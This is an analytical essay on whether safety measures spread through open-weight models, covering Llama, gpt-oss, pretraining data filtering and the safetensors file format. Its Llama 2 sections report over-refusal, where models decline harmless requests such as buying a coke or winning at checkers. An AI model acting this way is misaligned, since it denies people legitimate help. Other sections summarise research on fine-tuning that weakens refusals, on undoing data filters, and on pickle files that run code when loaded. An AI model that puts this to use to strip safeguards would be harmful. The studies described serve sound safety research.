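A developer who starts from the pretrained weights gets only whatever safety the pretraining filter achieved. Meta applied its refusal training to a copy of those weights, which it published as the instruction-tuned model, and Llama Guard is a separate model. The developer therefore has nothing to remove, so R, the cost of training a safety change out of the new release, is zero.

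Meta intended this. In *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) offers the pretrained model to developers whose uses "would benefit from custom policies". For example, a company making software for doctors may want a model that discusses overdoses frankly. The company can add refusal training suited to its users, but another developer can take the same model and add none.

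Even developers who keep the instruction-tuned weights must choose to add Llama Guard. In the model card reproduced in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta tells developers that they "should deploy" protections such as Llama Guard. This means running a second model alongside the first. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

The filter also blocks some harmless requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports tests of Llama Guard 3 with Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. In English, checking both prompts and answers cut harmful responses by 86% but raised false refusals by 102%. These are relative changes, so a model that wrongly refused 2% of harmless prompts without the filter would refuse about 4% with it. Checking only the answers cut harmful responses by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%, which looks like a much better tradeoff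 for most products.

A big advantage of a separate filter for spreading safety changes is that developers can add it to older models. Someone still using Llama 2 can put a newer Llama Guard in front of it without retraining anything, and Meta recommends the filters for other companies' models too. But the filter adds no capability. A developer who wants Llama 4 for its image input can use the model without Llama Guard 4, so adoption of the better model doesn't spread the filter.

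### The trouble with Llama 2-Chat

Refusal training can cause *over-refusal*, or false refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. When researchers asked the largest Llama 2-Chat model where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request" and that it could not help them obtain drugs.

The coke question comes from *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). They wrote 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, violence in video games, and historical events. They labelled each response by hand as an answer, a full refusal, or a partial refusal that mixed the two.

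| Model | Full refusals of safe prompts | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software places before each conversation. Meta's original system prompt for Llama 2-Chat stressed safety, and Meta dropped it after criticism, including from an early version of this study. Anyone running the model could also remove the prompt by deleting a few lines of text. The remaining refusals came from the weights. Even without the system prompt, the model would not help someone beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that this was "not appropriate or ethical". Fixing that required more training, which meant a new set of weights.

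Ordinary users met the problem less often than these figures suggest, because Röttger and colleagues chose prompts likely to cause it. Meta had also tested for false refusals, and Touvron and colleagues found them on only about 0.05% of its ordinary test prompts, even with all the safety data included in training. The rate was much higher on 210 prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and it rose as they added safety data. A homework helper might rarely run into this, but a company making a guide to violent video games would have run into it often. With the original system prompt, the model fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violence or crime in a safe setting such as a game.

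Mistral's model refused almost nothing, but it complied with the most dangerous prompts in the test. After Röttger and colleagues reported this, Mistral added a note saying it had left the model unmoderated on purpose. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and still answered over 90% of the safe ones. Meta could therefore hope to reduce false refusals without giving up much protection.

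### Fewer refusals as part of the upgrade

Developers had complained to Meta about Llama 2's refusals, and Meta promoted Llama 3 partly as a fix. As an example, Meta said a model should refuse "How do I kill my neighbor?" but answer "How do I kill a computer program?" In the launch announcement, it listed "substantially reduced false refusal rates" and more varied responses among the improvements from its new training methods.

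The method relied on what Meta calls borderline prompts, which are harmless questions worded like harmful ones. Meta's staff paired these prompts with helpful answers and trained the model on them alongside examples of refusals. They tracked the rates of harmful responses and false refusals as they adjusted the mixture, and added more borderline prompts in the most difficult risk areas. They also rewrote the refusals to improve their tone. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety, and larger models were better at telling dangerous prompts from borderline ones.

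Neither of Meta's two launch posts in April 2024 gives a false-refusal rate for Llama 2 or Llama 3, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Meta later wrote that Llama 3 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness much better than Llama 2, but acknowledged that outsiders cannot reproduce its internal safety tests. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter commentary on the launch, summed up Meta's safety document as the company saying it "didn't mess up false refusals again" and said most of the document looked like policy hedging.

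Over-refusal persisted in later releases. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) includes an example of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct refusing a harmless XSTest prompt. This is only one example, but it fits Meta's finding that small models struggle more to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. Meta reported that Llama 4 declined less than 2% of debated political and social questions, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also suggests a system prompt for Llama 4 to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, both of which its Llama 2 system prompt had made worse two years earlier.

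For a developer choosing whether to upgrade, Llama 3 raised G, the value of the extra capability, and lowered L, the value of what the safety training takes away. This was sensible product design, and it probably made developers more willing to keep the refusal training. But because Meta lowered L, Llama 3's success is poor evidence that people will accept a safety change that takes away a lot they value in exchange for a better model.

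### How many new models were built on Llama

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best figures on whose models developers build on. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models and used the base-model field on Hugging Face to find derivatives. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded files that just repackage a model to run on a personal computer. For each month, they calculated the share of new derivatives built on each organisation's models.

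Mistral, a French company, led in December 2023 with 57%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after Llama 3.1 came out, and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%. Lambert and Brand see the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point.

These percentages leave out derivatives whose makers did not fill in the base-model field, and they don't account for how much people use each derivative. They also count a derivative only if its immediate parent is on the list of tracked models, which could miss everything below the direct children in the IBM Granite family described earlier. Some families overlap. DeepSeek trained one of its popular models from Llama weights, and someone who fine-tunes that model presumably adds to DeepSeek's share. Spam also got through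 and caused most of a spike in Qwen's share in June 2024.

Lambert and Brand also have a cause to promote, because they began collecting data as part of a campaign for more investment in American open models. But Qwen's lead is far too large for these problems to explain, and Lambert and Brand's other measures show the same shift towards Chinese models.

One of those measures shows how fast people can leave when moving is easy. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, so switching can be as simple as changing the model's name in a line of code. Meta's share of the open-model traffic there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. (The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama.)

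However, people kept downloading the old models. Llama's total downloads on Hugging Face rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, although Llama 4 was several months old when that period began. About a third of all Llama downloads therefore came after Qwen had overtaken Llama. Some of these came from automated tests that fetched the same file repeatedly, but many products probably stayed on Llama while new projects started from Qwen.

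### Which Llama they used

Lambert and Brand break down derivatives by organisation, not by Llama generation. Their figures for individual models give a rough idea of the split between generations, though they measure downloads rather than derivatives. They list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. Adding up the downloads for the Llama models in those lists gives the following totals.

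| Generation | Released | Downloads in the top-ten lists | Share of the Llama total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 51.6 million | 10% |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 93.8 million | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 198.5 million | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 180.9 million | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 11.9 million | 2% |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | None in the lists | 0% |

These are lifetime totals, which favour older models, and they leave out anything outside the top ten, so they cannot show which versions people were using in May 2026. Still, the near absence of the two latest generations is striking. Llama 3.3 came in only one size, and Llama 4 does not appear. A Llama 4 model would have needed about 3.5 million downloads to make the list in its size class. The largest Llama 2-Chat had 4.9 million, though it had been available for almost two years longer than Llama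 4.

Size probably explains much of this. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models has 109 billion. Meta designed it to run on a single data-centre GPU, but few hobbyists own one, and fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model. The newest 8-billion-parameter Llama was still 3.1, so someone who needed a model of that size could not upgrade to get any improvements Meta made to safety training in Llama 4.

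Pretrained weights make up 150 million of the 537 million Llama downloads in the same lists, or 28%, which gives a rough idea of how many people skip the refusal training. The share could well be higher among people who build derivatives, because someone who only wants to chat with a model has little use for the pretrained version.

### What Meta could still influence

A safety change in a new Llama release can enter new derivatives only through developers who choose Llama. It could have reached at most 44% of new derivatives at the August 2024 peak and 11% in February 2026. The actual share would be lower. If half of the developers who choose Llama used the newest generation, and half of those started from the instruction-tuned weights, new refusal training would have entered 11% of new derivatives at the peak and less than 3% in February 2026. Fine-tuning could then weaken it. Under the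 same assumptions, a change to the pretraining data would reach twice as many derivatives, because it would be in both the base and instruction-tuned weights.

One encouraging reading of this history is that in 2024 a single company's training decisions could affect almost half of the new models people built, without any law or agreement requiring it. Alibaba is now in an even stronger position. If it put a safety change into the next Qwen pretrained models, and the change survived fine-tuning, it could spread more widely than any change Meta could have made to Llama.

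The less encouraging reading is that Meta's lead lasted only months. The most popular upstream company changed from Mistral to Meta to Alibaba in a little over two years, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models passed all of Mistral's models combined in monthly downloads within about half a year. Developers who dislike an upstream safety change can usually find another good model, so no upstream company can inconvenience developers much before they switch.

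Safety training does not seem to be why developers left Meta, though. Meta's share peaked after the company had reduced false refusals, then fell while it reduced them further. Developers bothered by the refusals could also have avoided them by starting from the pretrained weights, which is much easier than switching to another company's model. Performance and choice of sizes are better explanations. In December 2024 the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people pick the best model by default. Qwen also kept releasing the small models that most people download.

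So developers left for ordinary commercial reasons, and we don't know how many would leave over a safety change alone. But because they could leave easily, Meta had to take their complaints into account. This pressure was good in the case of over-refusal, since refusing harmless requests, such as one about checkers, protects nobody. The same pressure, which Alibaba also faces, would work against a safety change that removed something developers wanted.

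It is also unclear whether the move from Llama to Qwen made derivatives more or less safe. Finding out would require comparing fully trained derivatives of both families.

### Meta's open models in 2026

Meta still releases open-weight models, now under the name Muse. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on one consumer graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than the custom licences Meta used for Llama. Its size and licence make it a plausible base for many derivatives.

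Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. With 816 billion parameters, it is far too large for most people to fine-tune, although Meta says that two high-end Mac desktops can run it. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and that the model met its release thresholds in tests for the most severe risks. Meta again added the extra protection in the later stage of training, where it put most of Llama's, and it encourages developers to tune the model further.

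Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder model proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. This lets Meta correct Muse Wonder for all its users at once, but Meta has to attract developers to its open models without offering them its best work. The derivative shares in *The ATOM Report* end in February 2026, so they cannot show whether either of the open Muse models has won any of those developers back.

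## gpt-oss and filtered training data: whether a safety change survives fine-tuning

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which many people downloaded. OpenAI had filtered their pretraining data and then trained them to refuse harmful requests. How much of this safety work reaches derivatives depends on how well it survives further training by downstream developers. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even when the new training data are harmless. The effects of filtering last longer, at least for specialised knowledge, but studies differ widely on how much longer, and OpenAI's own filter seems to have made little difference even before any fine-tuning.

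### What OpenAI built into gpt-oss

Developers had plenty of reasons unrelated to safety to adopt the gpt-oss models. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 117 billion parameters, fits on a single data-centre GPU, and comes close to the company's closed o4-mini model in maths and coding. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters and runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

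Before pretraining the gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. After pretraining, it trained the models to refuse requests for things like illicit advice and to resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around refusals. It also trained them to follow the hosting company's rules over an app developer's, and the developer's over the user's instructions.

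In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss's refusals worked about as well as o4-mini's, but it was worse at putting system prompt instructions ahead of the user's. In one test, a user tried to make the model say a phrase that its system prompt forbade, and gpt-oss-120b followed the system prompt in 78% of cases, compared with 92% for o4-mini.

Developers who used Llama could skip the refusal training by starting from the pretrained weights. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models with refusal training already done, so R, the effort needed to remove the safety change, is no longer zero, though it may still be small.

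### How widely gpt-oss spread

Download totals favour small models and old ones. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the *relative adoption metric* (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the total number of downloads of model m by t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the target for size class b at the same age. Lambert and Brand set the target at the tenth-highest download count at that age among 20 leading models in the class. They use the tenth model instead of the average because one extremely popular model can raise an average. A score above 1 means a model is ahead of its target.

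| Days after release | Downloads of gpt-oss-120b | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 429,000 | 19.2 |
| 14 | 788,000 | 10.2 |
| 30 | 2.7 million | 13.1 |
| 60 | 6.5 million | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10.3 million | 21.7 |
| 180 | 21.5 million | 20.3 |

Lambert and Brand's summary puts gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at roughly 17 to 20 times the download target. This is impressive, but the target for models this large is low, about 1.1 million downloads at 180 days. By 23 May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, against 6.1 million for the next model in its class. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million, the most in its class but less than half as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct.

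The metric also counts downloads, not derivatives. Lambert and Brand don't name OpenAI among the companies whose models account for most new derivatives. Many people were probably running gpt-oss unmodified, with its refusal training intact, but the release may have put OpenAI's safety work into relatively few new derivatives.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the new training data are harmless. They suggested that the model might be forgetting what it had learned about harmful requests, but did not test the idea. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 138 fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

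One study started with eight instruction-tuned models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and several Qwen3 models. It fine-tuned them on five ordinary datasets, in most cases by training a LoRA adapter on just 1,600 examples. Three of the datasets contain general instructions with good answers, and the other two contain maths problems and medical exam questions. The study then tested each model on 288 harmful requests and counted its refusals as weakened if its compliance rate had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

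Refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 models. The table below covers the adapters for the seven models in the main experiment, with three training runs per model and dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Runs in which refusals weakened |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3 of 21 |
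| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. It complied with between 34% and 59% after training on any of the three instruction datasets, and with up to 84% when Cao and colleagues retrained all its weights instead of an adapter. Compliance rose much less in other models. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from about 2% to between 13% and 22%.

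Repeating the same training on the same model, with only the random starting conditions different, changed the compliance rate by up to 26 points. So a developer who tests one version of a derivative and later retrains it on the same data can't assume that the new version will refuse as reliably.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had removed the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two kinds about as well as before in all 138 models. Just before the answer began, the separation had fallen to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

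Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation. The fine-tuned models still detected harmful requests, but this had less influence on what they did next. Because they still detect such requests, they may need only a little training to refuse them again, though Cao and colleagues did not test any repairs.

Cao and colleagues' finding that maths data is mostly safe may not hold generally. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that protects refusals, reports that ordinary training on the same maths problems weakened them substantially. One of its test models was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs. The two teams may have used different training settings, in which case a developer can't predict the effect from the dataset alone. With the *RefusalGuard* method, the models kept much more of their safety behaviour and still did well at maths.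 But downstream developers have to choose to use it, and many who weaken refusals by accident won't know there is a problem.

Neither team tested gpt-oss. The researchers picked the datasets, so the figures don't show what share of real derivatives have weakened refusals. Still, general instruction data weakened refusals the most, and it is an obvious choice for anyone building an assistant.

### Deep Ignorance

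A model trained on filtered data never learns the removed material, so there is no trained behaviour for later training to disturb. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of how long this protection lasts in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtering the data for some models and not for others.

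O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning facts, mostly from virology and genetics, that relate to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves. The filter first looked for terms from a list drawn from specialised biology papers. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The milder version used the same rule for that stage, but in the final stage a small language model checked the flagged documents, and the researchers kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

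The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed topics. When they had to assess each possible answer separately, which prevents some kinds of guesswork, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but they acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size, so the experiment doesn't establish how much performance a competitive model would lose from strict filtering.

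O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The protection withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text with no special connection to biology, a test that matters more for ordinary derivatives. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the removed topics, while a safeguard added to a comparison model after pretraining quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

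A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. This weakens the protection in any product that can search the web, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browsing tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the human could do the same search, so the model may add less help in such cases. Another safeguard made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood every attack.

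Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against harms that require precise knowledge, such as laboratory facts, because few documents contain it and a filter can remove them. A model doesn't need such knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training for hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, and changes aimed at those harms will remain less likely to survive fine-tuning.

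### How durable is durable?

Three hundred million tokens is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that it is not much in absolute terms. It is about 1/1,800 of the text their models had trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable training data is available.

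Getting the data may be the hard part of undoing a filter. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions and datasets they relied on had cost over $200,000 to create, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This obstacle matters most for the first person to undo a filter, because anyone they share the restored model with can copy it like any other derivative.

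The follow-up studies of 2026 had mixed results, and none of their filtered language models is larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tested removing individual words and phrases as well as whole documents. Their largest model with word-level filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, the figure was about 1/30.

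Word-level filtering was also harder to undo than document filtering. Rathi and Radford compared both with a method that makes a trained model "unlearn" a topic. Undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning, while undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as much. The large advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found may therefore depend on the subject, the model's size, or how researchers decide that knowledge has returned.

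Filtering by document also made later refusal training less precise. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with document filtering refused harmless general questions almost as often as medical ones. The best model with word-level filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few other questions. An upstream developer who combines filtering with refusal training, as OpenAI did, could therefore get more false refusals if the filter is crude.

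*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports much lower durability for filtering alone. A one-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi then added suppression, training the model once every 50 steps to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the requirement to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many. Suppression reduced general ability only slightly but caused some loss in biology.

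The figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed for the filtered model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can probably achieve much of that improvement by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer specialised questions, which requires knowing facts.

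Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at others. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. They conclude that the filter was moderately effective but "not durable" against someone with modest resources and the relevant data.

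These findings are hard to extrapolate to a model as large as gpt-oss-120b. Several teams agree that filtering handicaps larger models more, but they disagree about how hard the handicap is to undo. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppression became harder to undo as models grew from 113 million to one billion parameters, but filtering alone did not.

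### OpenAI's filter in practice

The most direct evidence on gpt-oss comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), in which OpenAI staff studied how dangerous someone could make the model after its release. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in its training data by about half. To test whether this had worked, the staff compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had no such cut. They found that gpt-oss was not clearly worse at biology, which suggests that the cut had little effect.

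The two models may differ in other ways, so this is not a clean experiment. The result is still plausible, because the same fact often appears in many documents, and removing half of them may leave plenty for a model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that adding more biology data to gpt-oss might not produce quick gains either, but that would not be because of the filter.

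Downstream developers can't easily tell whether a model's training data was filtered strictly or only superficially. O'Brien and colleagues observe that the companies that mention filtering in their documentation don't give precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the effect. A developer who rebases onto a new model for its coding ability may therefore get a durable safety change or almost none, and the documentation could describe both the same way.

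### The capability spreads too

An obvious objection to bundling is that people can remove safeguards from open weights and keep all the new capabilities. Someone planning serious harm therefore benefits from a better model even if it is released with refusals. As with old versions that stay in circulation, the problem is worst where a single misuse could be catastrophic.

The usual reply is that a model should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models. To assess this for gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues trained their own versions, trying to make them as capable in biology and cybersecurity as a skilled and well-funded attacker could. They compared these with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed o3.

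Wallace and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below the "High" level of its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biology capabilities already available in open models but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

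OpenAI was judging its own product, although it had outside experts review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. The comparison with rival open models probably understated what an attacker could already do with them, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same adversarial training. On the other hand, their versions of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model in one set of outside biology tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for those tests.

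OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model and added two newer models partway through. It then cited the newer models' progress as evidence that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The problem with this argument is that gpt-oss could have looked like a larger step a few months earlier, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If each new release raises the best open model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge by 3 points, and every developer considers anything under 5 points acceptable, the score will rise by 30 points after ten releases without any developer breaking its own rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this, and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They also think even small open models could reach the High level if progress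 continues at a similar pace.

The marginal-risk argument is hard to combine with bundling. A new release has to be clearly better than its rivals to make people switch, but if it is also better at dangerous tasks, the argument fails. The solution is to improve the model at tasks developers care about, such as coding, while keeping hazardous knowledge out of it. A strict filter might do this, because the model would still lack that knowledge after someone removed its refusals. OpenAI's filter apparently did not, since gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Even a strictly filtered model will probably make better use of documents in its prompt as its general ability improves, and that improvement is also what persuades people to adopt it.

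## Safetensors: a safer file format that also loads faster

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, changes only the file that holds a model's weights, whereas data filtering and refusal training change what the model knows or does. It replaces an older format called pickle, in which a model file can contain code that takes over the computer of anyone who loads it. Safetensors files also load faster, and the most common model software now saves in the new format by default. New models have mostly switched, but older ones have changed much more slowly, even where someone else had already converted them.

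### How a model file can run code

Most developers build models in Python, and pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the object. Most instructions do harmless things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But some fetch a Python function by name, and others run that function on whatever input the file supplies. Honest developers use these instructions to rebuild complicated objects.

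An attacker can use it to fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model file that begins with a command to delete everything on the victim's machine. The command runs while the model is loading. Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011 and have found models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control.

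A safetensors file consists of a short header followed by blocks of numbers. The header lists each block with details such as its name and data type. The file contains no instructions, so the loading software just reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. But developers can't save custom Python objects this way, and the software has to get the model's design from somewhere else.

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to check the code that reads and writes these files. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues delivered their report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023), on 3 May 2023. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) lists the work as taking two weeks. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find missing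 checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models with unusual designs come with their own Python code, which runs during loading if the user allows it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories (online folders where developers publish models) containing such code across five model-sharing sites. An attacker can put malicious code in these Python files even when the weights are published as safetensors.

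### Speed and defaults

Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* gives safety as the main reason to use the format and loading speed as a secondary one. Reported speedups vary by source and setup. EleutherAI's post says that files load around 100 times faster on a CPU. The project's own description, copied in GitLink's *Safetensors*, reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds instead of 10 minutes. Part of that gain comes from letting each GPU read only some of the weights instead of the whole file.

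A later test found a much smaller difference. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compared the formats on 11 models and found that safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast, a difference of at most about six seconds. Pickle was 1.26 to 1.51 times as fast at saving files of about a gigabyte or more. Someone who switches between image models all day would notice the faster loading, but for many developers it is a small benefit.

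Defaults probably mattered more. Many developers load and save models with Transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face. Version 4.30.0 made safetensors a required part of the library, according to the release notes in *pypi transformers 4.30.0*. The same release added support for 4-bit quantization. Because the two changes were bundled, anyone who upgraded for quantization also got the safer format.

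From that version on, Transformers loaded the safetensors file whenever a repository had one. Version 4.35.0, released in November 2023, also began saving PyTorch models as safetensors by default, according to the notes in *pypi transformers 4.35.0*. PyTorch is the main software framework for building models, and its own save function writes pickle. A developer in a GitHub discussion recalls that Hugging Face left the option to save in the new format off at first, then made it the default a few releases later. The same developer recommended that another library look for a safetensors file first and fall back to the old one, so that existing models would keep working.

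Other software later adopted safetensors. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, supports the format directly. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default for distributing models on the company's site, and says Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use it. That could bring the format to developers who save their models without any Hugging Face library.

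### Converting other people's models

A new default format doesn't change files that are already online. To convert those, Hugging Face built a tool that copies the weights from a PyTorch file into a safetensors file and sends the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept with a click. Anyone can use the tool on any public repository, so the request often comes from a stranger.

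Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these requests, covering 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. Owners accepted 93% of the requests from Hugging Face's own staff.

The study also followed 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were modified in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% were accepted requests from the tool. Developers made the other 18 or so by other means, mostly after the Transformers default changed in November 2023, so even these may not reflect a decision about security. One person, who also contributed to the safetensors project, made the earliest conversions within days of the format's release.

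Judging by the study's percentages, about 400 of the 1,032 repositories (39%) accepted a conversion. This overstates adoption among old models, because the sample includes only repositories updated in 2024, and accepting a conversion that year counted as an update. Of the owners who accepted, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch file.

We mostly don't know why owners ignored the requests. Only 27 of them had comments from at least two people. In these, the main concern was whether the converted file worked, and some developers reported that it crashed, failed to load or performed worse. Casey and colleagues suggest that many owners don't trust the tool or don't want to use it. But requests also stay open when an owner has abandoned the repository, and we can't tell from the figures which requests were abandoned and which were unwanted.

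Security was another reason for caution. The tool had to open a pickle file to convert it, and in February 2024 researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could exploit this step to hijack the conversion service.

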